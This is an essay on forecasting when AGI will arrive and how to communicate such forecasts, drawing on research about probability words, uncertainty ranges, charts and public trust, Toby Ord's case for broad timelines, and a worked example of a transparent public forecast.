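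Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027 but never published criteria for judging the prediction. If the company says in July 2027 that it has built such a system but not released it, the public will be unable to check the claim directly, much as Hiram Edson's critics could not check his claim that the event the Millerites predicted for 1844 had taken place in heaven. Unlike Edson's claim, though, this one can be tested, because independent testers can examine an unreleased model.

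Some older predictions show why the criteria have to be set before the date passes. CDAMM reports that in 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence most likely within thirty years, and by 2030 at the latest. The thirty years ended in 2023, and 2030 is close enough that somebody should settle now what would count. Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that by 2019 computers would match the brain's processing power, leaving no clear distinction between humans and computers. People can at least use numbers to argue about processing power, but there is no test for whether a clear distinction remains. Such vague wording probably helps explain why Kurzweil graded his own predictions so much more generously than volunteers did.

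### Confident sceptics

Sceptics can protect a belief in the same way, by naming something AI will not do and then deciding, once AI does it, that it never mattered. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, when IBM's Deep Blue was playing the world champion Garry Kasparov, Hofstadter said he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't.

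This moved the threshold, but it was reasonable. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its success showed that chess doesn't need general intelligence. Hofstadter's mistake still should have made him less sure about the next ability he thought required general intelligence. He eventually revised his views in the other direction, saying in a 2023 interview that recent AI had undermined some of his core beliefs.

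A sceptic who has moved the threshold for AGI five times, each time with equal confidence, has a worse record than one who has moved it once. For both, the useful question is which result would change their mind, and they need to answer it before the result comes in.

Gary Marcus has made some claims that can be checked on a set date and some that can't. The title of his March 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, gives no date or score, so Marcus can cite any remaining error as evidence for it, and his opponents can cite any new model as evidence against it. Less than three months later, he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by 2029. He listed five tasks, including answering questions about a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and said he would lose if AI could do three of them. Musk did not take the bet, but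 the list is public, so anyone can use it in 2029 to check what Marcus says then.

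## What research shows about communicating uncertainty

Readers can misunderstand even a careful probability distribution. Intelligence analysts, climate scientists and weather forecasters had this problem long before AGI forecasters did, and psychologists have tested some of the solutions. Only one experiment seems to have tested how people respond to forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

### Kent's "serious possibility"

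In March 1951, American intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official later asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

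He and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a scale to prevent this. They began with 11 phrases, decided that their evidence could never justify such fine distinctions, and started again with five:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
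| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Kent reserved "possible", "could" and "may" for events whose odds analysts couldn't estimate. By this standard, the "could" in Anthropic's submission to the US government about powerful AI gave no odds. The "we expect" in its blog post would mean about 75%, Kent's figure for "probable", because he hoped readers would come to understand such phrases that way.

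Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that he was giving language a false precision. They also pointed out, and Kent admitted, that many readers would miss his meaning however carefully he wrote. At the time, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey that found general agreement about "probable" and much disagreement about many other expressions. Kent never got his colleagues to adopt the scale as a fixed vocabulary.

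### The climate panel's scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, adopted a fixed vocabulary for expressing probability. In its 2007 report, "likely" meant a probability above 66% and "very likely" one above 90%.

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports a test of whether readers understood these terms, with 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois. Each volunteer read 13 sentences from the report, a few slightly altered, and estimated the probability that the report's authors had in mind. One group saw only the words, and a second could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each term. One was shown the official range and the other a narrower one.

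The table compares the median estimates of the first two groups with those of the last two:

| Term | Intended meaning | No numbers in the sentence | Numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the phrases came without numbers, the median reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". When volunteers read that it was "very likely" that the late twentieth century was the Northern Hemisphere's warmest 50-year period in 500 years, a quarter of them thought this meant a probability below 70%.

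Putting numbers next to the words in the sentence cut the share of estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. The improvement is worthwhile but surprisingly small, since these volunteers could have got every answer right by copying the numbers. Awkward wording may explain some of the errors, because several sentences with "unlikely" contained a double negative. But people also read "very likely" as weaker than the IPCC intended, and the sentences with that term had no double negatives. The table of definitions helped only slightly.

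Budescu later repeated the test with more than 11,000 volunteers in 24 countries and 17 languages. Fordham University reports that the vast majority of volunteers took "very likely" to mean around 70%. For the most extreme terms, adding numbers doubled the share of interpretations that matched the IPCC's definitions.

If a forecaster calls AGI before 2030 "very unlikely" and means 5%, many readers could think the chance is closer to one in three.

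### Ranges, hedges and trust

Scientists and journalists often leave out uncertainty because they fear they will lose the public's trust if they admit it. This fear led van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues to run five experiments with 5,780 people in total, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020).

In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. A third of the versions gave a single figure, such as 1,484,000 people unemployed. Others added either a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000") or a verbal hedge saying there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.5 alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the hedge.

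Three more online experiments had broadly similar results. The next table combines all four experiments and compares each format with stating no uncertainty. The effects are in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Effect on | Range | Verbal hedge |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

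An effect of 0.15 is hard to notice in practice. If we picked at random one person who had seen a range and one who hadn't, the one who hadn't would trust the figure more about 54% of the time, assuming trust follows a bell curve. With the hedge instead of the range, it would be about 65%.

The fifth experiment ran on the BBC News website on 15 October 2019. Readers of a story about jobs saw an unemployment rate of "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)", and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Those who saw the range thought the figure slightly more uncertain, by 0.19 standard deviations, but their trust in the figure and in the statisticians was not significantly lower. The word "estimated" alone had no clear effect, and people in an earlier experiment hadn't taken it as a sign of uncertainty either.

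People given the hedge weren't told how far off the figure might be, so they could imagine a much larger error than the range allowed. Some of their extra distrust may have been a sensible reaction to being told less, so these results don't show that words are worse than numbers at conveying the same information.

Lower trust in a figure can be appropriate. If an AGI date could easily be wrong by ten years, readers should rely on it less once they know that. A forecaster has more reason to worry about her own reputation than about trust in the figure, but the ranges hardly affected trust in the source.

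The fourth experiment used a national sample and was about migration, which is a disputed subject, as AGI is. People who disliked immigration trusted the official figures less, but adding uncertainty affected them no differently from anyone else. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range did not significantly change how uncertain the number seemed. Most people probably don't know whether 142,000 is a large margin of error for unemployment, but they are more likely to recognise that 25 years is a wide margin for AGI.

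### Uncertain experts and disagreeing experts

Van der Bles and colleagues ran experiments on imprecision, in which a single source gives a range. A range for AGI can also reflect disagreement between experts, which accounts for about half of the variation in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

People can act differently when experts disagree than when experts agree on an uncertain range. In a 2011 study by Laure Cabantous and colleagues, American insurance professionals priced policies using the advice of two experts. Sometimes both experts gave the same range for the chance of a disaster, and sometimes each gave a different single figure. The insurers charged more in both cases than when they knew the probability. For floods and hurricanes, they charged more when the experts disagreed than when they gave the same range, but for fires they charged less.

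Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed experiments on science communication in 2020 and found that error ranges and probabilities generally had neutral or positive effects on public audiences, while reports of disagreement among scientists tended to have negative effects. One plausible reason is that disagreement gives people grounds to suspect that some experts are incompetent or biased.

A summary of AGI forecasts such as "Experts expect AGI between 2030 and 2060" could mean that ten experts each give that range, or that five are sure of 2030 and five are sure of 2060. In the second case, giving the single range will probably damage trust less than reporting the disagreement, but it describes a view that none of the experts holds.

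### What people see in a chart

In 1987 Harald Ibrekk and Granger Morgan showed educated non-specialists nine kinds of chart depicting an uncertain quantity. When asked for the mean, people looking at a density curve tended to pick its peak. On an AGI forecast, the peak usually comes years before the mean.

Unlike the density curve, the cumulative curve lets people read the chance of AGI by 2040 off the chart, but some of Ibrekk and Morgan's subjects badly misjudged the mean when they used it. Ibrekk and Morgan recommended printing the cumulative curve directly above the density curve, on the same horizontal scale, with the mean marked on both. Rusty knowledge of statistics did not help the subjects read any of the charts.

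A quantile dot plot replaces the curve with a number of equally likely outcomes, each drawn as a dot. If there are 20 dots, each one stands for a 5% chance, so people can count instead of judging areas. The median answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, roughly combined, would look like this:

| Period | Dots |
|---|---|
| Up to 2039 | 4 |
| 2039 to 2050 | 4 |
| 2050 to 2065 | 4 |
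| 2065 to 2100 | 4 |
| Later or never | 4 |

The last row is useful because a density curve has no obvious place for "never". A cumulative curve can show it by levelling off below 100%, though readers have to notice that it does.

In 2018, Michael Fernandes and colleagues tested dot plots by having people repeatedly decide when to leave for a bus, with pay that depended on their choices. People who saw a 50-dot plot earned 97% of the best possible expected payoff, five percentage points more than people who saw only a single predicted time. People who saw cumulative curves did nearly as well, and both groups did better than people who saw written probabilities.

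Fan charts show how a quantity might change, with bands that widen into the future and are darkest in the middle. The Bank of England used them for its inflation forecasts from the 1990s. In a 2024 review, Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, recommended that the Bank drop them, partly because the public gave them little attention.

In AI forecasting, a fan chart might show the length of task that AI can complete over time. A reader who wants a date for AGI has to find the task length it requires and read across the chart to see when the fan reaches that length. Suppose AGI requires a certain task length, and the fan covers the middle 80% of the probability. If the upper edge reaches that length in 2028, the middle line in 2032 and the lower edge in 2045, AI has a 10% chance of getting there by 2028, 50% by 2032 and 90% by 2045, assuming it doesn't lose abilities it already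 has. Anyone who looks only at the middle line will see only the 2032 date.

### How a range becomes a single prediction

The best-studied example of this mistake is the hurricane forecast cone. The US National Hurricane Center has long used its recent forecast errors to size the cone so that the storm's centre should stay inside about two thirds of the time. The cone widens because the forecast becomes less certain, but many people think it shows the storm growing. Others assume that everywhere outside the cone is safe.

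Forecast maps often also had a line down the middle of the cone. In August 2004 the line for Hurricane Charley ran towards Tampa, but the storm turned and struck the Florida coast well to the south. The area it hit had been inside the cone, yet many residents were surprised because they had watched the line. Kenneth Broad and colleagues studied that hurricane season in Florida and found that people often misread the cone.

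Removing the line doesn't prevent every misreading. Lace Padilla and colleagues replaced the cone with a bundle of possible tracks. Fewer people then thought the storm was growing, but viewers tended to believe that a town directly under a track was in more danger than a town between two tracks.

People can also mistake the ends of a range for two separate predictions. In 2013 Sonia Savelli and Susan Joslyn showed people a forecast of the day's highest temperature, with a bracket marking its likely range. About a third took the top of the bracket for the daytime high and the bottom for the night-time low. A range of years could cause a similar error, because "2029–2055" looks like the start and end dates of something.

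A third possibility is that readers choose the part of the range that suits them. Van der Bles and colleagues cite earlier research in which Americans' beliefs about climate change and gun laws affected which parts of a range they thought were more likely. Someone who already fears AI could read "2029–2055" and remember 2029, while a sceptic could remember 2055.

### Does an earlier AGI date worry people more?

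In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran a survey experiment with 2,440 American adults. A control group received no date. Three other groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, with a different date for each group (2026, 2030 or 2060). Everyone then said how worried they were about losing their jobs and whether they supported policies such as a universal basic income, limits on automation and money for retraining.

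UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that reading any forecast made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment caused by technology, but earlier dates generally didn't worry them more than later ones. None of the forecasts changed support for the policies. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss, perhaps because people found that date more believable.

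That last result needs careful interpretation, because an effect can be statistically significant for 2060 and fall just short for 2026 even if the two dates worried people about equally. The overall finding is more reliable. If the four groups were the same size, each had 610 people, and a comparison between two of them had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. A large effect of the date is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a small one.

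People's existing beliefs may explain why the dates had so little effect. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reported that the median respondent in a 2023 survey of Americans expected AGI in two years, excluding those who said it would never happen. Someone who already expects AGI in 2025 has no reason to be alarmed by a forecast of 2026. The median for human-level AI in the same survey was five years, so apparently many respondents thought AGI would be easier to achieve than human-level AI.

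A reader who doesn't think AGI will ever arrive can ignore a forecast of when it will. When researchers in Sweden asked when computers or robots would be able to do all types of jobs as well as people, most respondents didn't think it would ever happen, according to *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025). Only 12% expected it within ten years.

Menon and Zhang tested one short text about jobs, so we can't infer from their results how people respond to years of news coverage or to warnings about extinction. They also varied only the year. No experiment seems to have compared a bare AGI date with the same forecast written as a range, a probability or a chart, which is the comparison forecasters most need when deciding how to publish.

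### From weather and statistics to AGI

The findings about probability words are the most likely to hold for AGI forecasts. Readers in 24 countries misunderstood "very likely" in much the same way, and the mistake doesn't depend on the topic being climate.

The findings about trust are less certain to apply to AGI forecasts, because van der Bles and colleagues mostly tested facts about the present, such as how many people were unemployed. People already expect forecasts to be uncertain, so giving a range might reduce trust in an AGI forecaster even less than it did in the experiments. But the figures in those experiments came from official reports and civil servants, and readers may be more suspicious of a company that sells AI.

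The width of AGI ranges won't necessarily make people distrust them. In the third experiment, some people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. Although the top of that range is nearly 13 times the bottom, including the range didn't significantly reduce trust in the figure. People who saw the same range written as "±99,000" trusted the figure less, but this format didn't significantly reduce trust in the next experiment.

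A bigger difference is that people get practice with weather forecasts. They see them every day and soon find out whether it rained, so they can learn roughly what a 70% chance means. Nobody can learn this way from AGI forecasts. Dot plots helped bus passengers, who made the same kind of decision again and again, but they may be less helpful to someone who looks at one AGI chart and decides whether to change careers.

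The hardest problem is the disputed definition of AGI. Budescu and colleagues found that readers took "likely" to mean a higher probability in a sentence about a vague event (the most extreme hot and cold days and nights) than in one about four metres of sea-level rise. The two sentences differed in other ways too, so vagueness may not be the cause. If it is, a loose definition of AGI could make it sound more probable even when the forecaster uses the same probability term.

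Giving a probability isn't enough to make a forecast clear, because people who read "a 50% chance of AGI by 2033" may imagine anything from a better chatbot to a world without jobs. Researchers could measure this problem by giving participants the same probability and year but different definitions of AGI, then asking what they expect to see in 2033.

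## Ways of stating AI timelines in public

A forecaster with a probability distribution for AGI's arrival still has to decide what to say when a minister or journalist asks when it will arrive. Toby Ord thinks the best short answer is "We don't know", provided that people then plan for the full range of dates this leaves open. Other forecasters publish medians, tables of probabilities or stories, and they disagree about how much an audience can take in.

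### Ord's case for broad timelines

In his March 2026 Forethought essay, Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. He means a distribution that gives serious weight both to AGI arriving next year and to it arriving decades from now.

He begins with the fact that well-informed people still disagree. A forecaster who gives a narrow range has to think it very unlikely that any equally capable colleague sees the matter more clearly than she does. But when she disagrees with an equal, the other person is right about half the time. Many of these colleagues also come from other fields and know things she can't easily assess.

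The experts' own distributions are wide too. In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their curves overlapped a lot and had the same shape, stretched by different amounts. Ord also looked at Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading estimates for transformative AI, in which every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

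Ord also thinks most people treat a named year as the moment they can start complaining that nothing has happened, though academics may hope they will understand it as a median. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, people may dismiss the forecaster and everyone else who works on the subject.

Ord's own median forecast for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 12 years away, so a lognormal curve with the same median and lower end would put the upper end at 48 years. Ord's upper end is about twice that, so he gives more weight to a very long wait than that curve would.

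He repeated these figures in a July interview, Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), and gave some reasons for the long tail. AI has improved fastest in mathematics and coding, where it can check an answer and try again. An AI that learned to run a café by the same trial and error would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. If more computing power hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the mid-2030s, the field may need new ideas, which could take any length of time.

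### When disagreement should widen a forecast

A second forecast can narrow the range of likely dates even when it disagrees with the first. Suppose two forecasters study separate evidence. One says 2032 and the other 2040, and each has a typical error of 10 years. Two estimates that rough would differ by about 11 years on average, so a gap of 8 is no surprise. It is sensible to average them, which gives 2036 with a typical error of 10/√2, or about 7 years.

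Ord thinks it is reasonable to mix the three experts' curves, giving each some weight. Mixing the two curves in this example would widen the typical error to √(10² + 4²), or about 10.8 years. That would be too cautious if the evidence were separate. But AGI forecasters mostly study the same trends and read one another's work, so averaging removes much less of their error, and Ord's method is closer to right.

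Disagreement is most worrying when it is larger than the forecasters' own intervals allow. If one is nearly sure AGI will arrive in 2027–2029 and the other is nearly sure of 2045–2060, at least one is overconfident, and an outsider may be unable to tell which. The outsider need not weight them equally, since Ord's "half the time" applies only to equals. But even giving the second forecaster only 20% weight produces an 80% interval that extends into the early 2050s.

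Disagreement should have no effect when it arises because two people are forecasting different events or one is using last year's data. They should correct the mismatch and compare their forecasts again. Ord's advice is therefore sound for most people at present, mainly because the experts share so much evidence and still can't settle the question.

### One distribution, stated five ways

Ord uses Kokotajlo's distribution to show how much a single number leaves out. The distribution is for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and Kokotajlo made it before he shortened his timelines in April 2026. The table restates it in five ways.

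| Form | Statement | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | "AGI in 2028" | The most likely year | The 73% chance that AGI hasn't arrived by then |
| Median | "Even odds by 2030" | The halfway point | How early or late AGI could be |
| Interval | "An 80% chance that it arrives between 2027 and some time after 2050" | The breadth | Which part of the range is most likely |
| Presidential terms | "28% in this term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later" | The rough shape, in periods that officials plan around | Differences within a term, and how long the tail is |
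| Plain sentence | "It could be next year or six presidential terms from now, with a one-in-five chance that it's outside even that range" | The breadth, in everyday words | The concentration in the early years |

Ord objects to giving the median because nearly everyone would take "4 years" to mean something like three to five years. Giving an interval prevents that mistake, but people could easily assume that every year in the range is equally likely.

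The presidential terms are the most informative of the five versions. Adding the first two gives a 63% chance before January 2033, which readers couldn't work out from the other four. But the terms can mislead because they cover periods of different lengths. The next term is the most likely, although the most likely year, 2028, falls in the current one. When Ord wrote, the current term had less than three years left, so its probability averaged about 10 percentage points per year, compared with just under 9 for the next term.

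The plain sentence adapts what Ord imagines a smart policymaker would say after finally understanding the chart. His policymaker first concludes that Kokotajlo has "no idea when it will happen". Ord admits that this understates how informative the distribution is, and the understatement is large. If the probability inside the 80% interval were spread evenly, the chance of arrival before January 2033 would be about 30%, less than half of Kokotajlo's figure.

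A more informative sentence would be "It will probably come before 2033, but there's about a one-in-four chance that it takes until 2037 or later." This is no longer than Ord's version and conveys both the concentration of probability in the early years and the long tail. However, it leaves out the chance of arrival next year, which a minister responsible for emergencies would want to know.

### Fixed years, milestones and conditions

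Probabilities of AGI arriving by several fixed years are easier to compare than median arrival dates, which tend to move later as time passes without AGI. The question "Will AGI arrive by 2036?" stays the same and can eventually be answered. A forecast should include at least one distant year and a probability for "later or never", so that readers can see how likely the forecaster thinks a very late arrival, or none, is. People give different answers when asked how likely AGI is by a given year than when asked by what year it reaches a given probability, so a forecaster should try both and reconcile the answers before publishing.

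She also has to choose a milestone. Ord chose the point by which most plans need to have produced results. His examples were AI that could take over the world, AI that has made half of people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the pace of technological progress. In a LessWrong discussion of the Forethought essay, a commenter objected that these could come years apart and need separate distributions. Another replied that by the time AI had done the last two, it would be speeding up AI research so much that AI able to take over the world would soon follow.

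Without settling that argument, a forecaster can at least say whether her date is when all of the conditions will be met or when the first one will be. But a more precise milestone isn't always better. The date when AI can replace 99% of remote jobs may depend on a few jobs that only people can legally do, and these have little to do with whether the world has changed. It may be best to publish one date that outsiders can check, another for the event that matters, and an estimate of the gap between them.

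Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts because a bare probability tells an official little about whether her decision would change the outcome. Conditions can also tell her what to watch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a pilot study that asked how likely AI was to make as much progress in two years as it had made between 2018 and 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. In scenarios where AI does better than human researchers on month-long projects, the estimate rose to 18%. (This is presumably the superforecasters' figure, since the experts were already above it.)

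The two numbers make month-long research projects an obvious thing to monitor. They also imply an upper bound on the probability the superforecasters give that milestone. If that probability is *q*, then 0.18 × *q* can't exceed the overall 8%, so *q* is at most about 44%. This is only a rough check, because it treats the group's medians as one person's beliefs.

### Revision logs

A forecaster can publish each revision with its date, the old figure, the new one and the reason. The AI Futures Project does most of this. In their spring 2026 update, Kokotajlo and colleagues reminded readers that they had promised to revise in both directions, and said they tentatively planned to publish every quarter. The second-quarter update did not appear until August. The group attributed the delay to finishing *AI 2040* and a post on regulation, and to the time it took to change the model.

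That is an ordinary delay, but a fixed publication date matters because a forecaster who can choose when to publish may wait, perhaps without noticing, until the news supports what she already thinks.

Logs should include corrections too. In the discussion of the spring update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, another forecaster wrote that his views lay between Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's. He then rechecked his numbers and corrected himself, saying he was close to Lifland, with a somewhat earlier date for the automated coder and a later one for AI that matches top experts. He added that his views weren't very stable on reflection. Readers deciding how much to trust a median would want to know how stable the forecaster's views are, but few forecasters volunteer this.

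### Planning across scenarios

A scenario shows what a date would mean in practice, but a probability attached to a scenario is ambiguous. *AI 2027* was meant to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, Lifland told AXRP. Scott Alexander gave a one-in-five chance that AI would progress at least as fast as in the story, while Lifland gave 10–20% to the particular goals the AI has in it. If the two are independent, the chance of both is about 0.2 × 0.15, or 3%, and every further detail lowers it. Authors should therefore say whether their probability is for the pace of progress or for the story's specific events.

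Bengio and colleagues avoid this difficulty by giving no probabilities for the four 2030 scenarios in their report. The scenarios come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
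|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Airliner speeds, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can use a computer but is poor at learning new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law |
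| Progress accelerates | The equal of a human remote worker, or better, at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible. Their summary says that progress could "slow or plateau", "continue at current rates" or "accelerate dramatically". Experts who agree on little else can accept this wording, and it makes it harder for an official to ignore an outcome she dislikes. But Kokotajlo, who in March gave nearly even odds to something like dramatic acceleration by the end of 2030, could accept the wording as easily as a sceptic who gives that outcome a 2% chance. It would not help an official decide how to divide a budget between the scenarios.

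Sarma and colleagues think officials can do a lot without agreeing on probabilities. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan because it is plausible and would be terrible, without waiting for a consensus on how likely it is. AGI forecasts should likewise help governments choose which situations to prepare for. Some preparations, such as hiring people who can test AI systems, are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or by some unexpected route.

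The timing of other measures depends on their purpose. Sarma and colleagues want security policy to respond to what AI can do in the laboratory and to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts. Help for displaced workers can wait for signs of displacement, but governments have to start early on the systems to deliver it, which take years to build. Ord makes a similar point to Wiblin using the example of a town near a volcano. If experts disagree about whether the volcano will erupt within one year or ten, the town needs an evacuation plan now and should start building earthworks to divert the lava.

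Probabilities are hard to avoid when a measure is expensive and useful only if AGI comes soon. To be worthwhile, a measure like this must save at least five times its cost in that scenario if the scenario has a 20% chance, and at least fifty times if it has a 2% chance. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that people can use the danger of being unprepared to justify almost any spending, and that the harm done by bad regulation is easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions it prevented.

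### Indicators agreed beforehand

Sarma and colleagues also want governments to decide in advance which developments would make them reconsider. Their examples include AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they caution against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks meant to last for years, and no single result changed policy dramatically.

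The two pieces of advice are compatible if the indicator triggers a review instead of a policy, but the wording has to be more precise than in these examples. One official could cite METR's time horizons and say that the several-week threshold was far away, while another could cite the enormous, easily checked software jobs that AI often completes and say that AI had already crossed it. A usable indicator would name the set of projects, the success rate and the people who judge the results.

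Forecasters can also say how much a result would change their forecast, for example, "If this happens by December, my probability rises from 30% to 45%." This commits them to a specific update before they know the result. It also reveals disagreements that a median hides, because two people with the same median date may respond quite differently to the same news.

### Disputes over the public message

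Some people who worry about AGI think forecasters should simplify. They argue that an audience told "there's a good chance AGI is near" will remember either "AGI is near" or "AGI isn't near", whatever the speaker intended. The speaker should therefore make sure they remember "AGI is near", because preparing too early is a safer mistake than being unprepared. The best reply is that some listeners will remember the uncertainty. Officials and researchers who understand probabilities make many of the important decisions, and they will distrust anyone who claims to know the year.

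The reply is stronger, because a forecaster can be both brief and accurate. "A one-in-three chance by 2032" is about as short as "AGI will be here soon". Some people will still misremember it, but the mistake will be theirs, and anyone can look up what the forecaster said.

People also disagree about whether to warn of an early date that will probably pass without AGI. Those in favour point out that the world would be least prepared for an early arrival, so a 20% chance of one deserves far more than 20% of the attention. Ord agrees that governments do too little to prepare for it. Those against object that the warning will look mistaken four times out of five. If AGI then comes in 2035, the people who gave the warning may have lost their influence just when others need to listen to them. Ord gives this as one reason to avoid claims that a long wait for AGI would discredit.

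Both concerns are reasonable, and stating a probability mostly addresses both. "A 20% chance by the end of 2028" conveys the urgency and remains a defensible forecast if AGI has not arrived by then. Titles and slogans are too short to include the probability, as *AI 2027* showed, so they are safer without a year.

Other campaigners would stop leading with dates. They say dates invite quibbling about the forecast, frighten newcomers and seldom change what anyone should do. A plan that has to change whenever a company releases a model was probably a poor one. Dates also lead people to abandon good projects that would finish after the median forecast date. Ord gives about a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so on his view a book that takes five years to have an impact keeps about 80% of its expected value.

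The best argument for giving dates is that some decisions depend on them. Ord told Wiblin that it would be pointless for Europe to try to build its own alternative to American AI if transformative AI is two years away, but that with ten years it could be the most important project of all. Some people in government have also started paying attention to AGI because of forecasts backed by evidence. It makes sense to begin with the date if a decision depends on it, as Europe's does, and otherwise with the proposal. A campaign for better testing of AI systems, for example, can mention timelines later without weakening its case.

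### A model statement

The left column of this table, read from top to bottom, is a complete public forecast by an imaginary forecaster. The right column explains each part.

| Statement | Reason |
|---|---|
| "1 January 2027. I think there is about a one-in-three chance of AGI by the end of 2032." | Many people will see only this sentence, so it contains a probability and a deadline. |
| "By AGI I mean a single AI system that can do at least 190 of 200 listed desk jobs as well as an experienced employee, in trials run by independent testers. It need not be on sale." | She publishes the list with the forecast. The threshold of 190 stops a few odd jobs from deciding the date, and the last sentence makes clear that she is dating capability and not deployment. |
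| "My probabilities are 15% by the end of 2029, 35% by 2032, 50% by 2036 and 75% by 2050. The other 25% covers later dates and never." | Readers can compare fixed years with other forecasts. The median is there for anyone who needs it, but it isn't the headline. |
| "This allows for a 20% chance that governments seriously slow AI down before 2033. My figure for 2032 is 40% without a slowdown and 15% with one." | 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%. A reader who expects different politics can put in her own number. |
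| "On my own reading of the evidence I would say 45%. I have lowered it because colleagues I respect expect slower progress." | Anyone who combines forecasts can use the 45% and avoid counting the colleagues twice. |
| "A year ago I gave 30% by the end of 2032. I raised it because AI did better than I expected in trials at real companies." | The old figure is for the same deadline, so the change reflects her opinion and not the passing of a year. |
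| "If an AI system can do 20 of the 200 jobs by the end of 2027, which I think is 25% likely, I expect to move to about 50% for 2032. Otherwise I expect to move to about 30%." | 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 30% = 35%, so her present figure already allows for both results. |
| "I will publish my next forecast on 1 July 2027, whatever has happened." | She can't wait for favourable news. |

The second row would cost the most, because somebody would have to pay for trials in 200 jobs. If nobody does, she could instead forecast the verdict of a named panel, though that has the same drawback as LEAP's vote.
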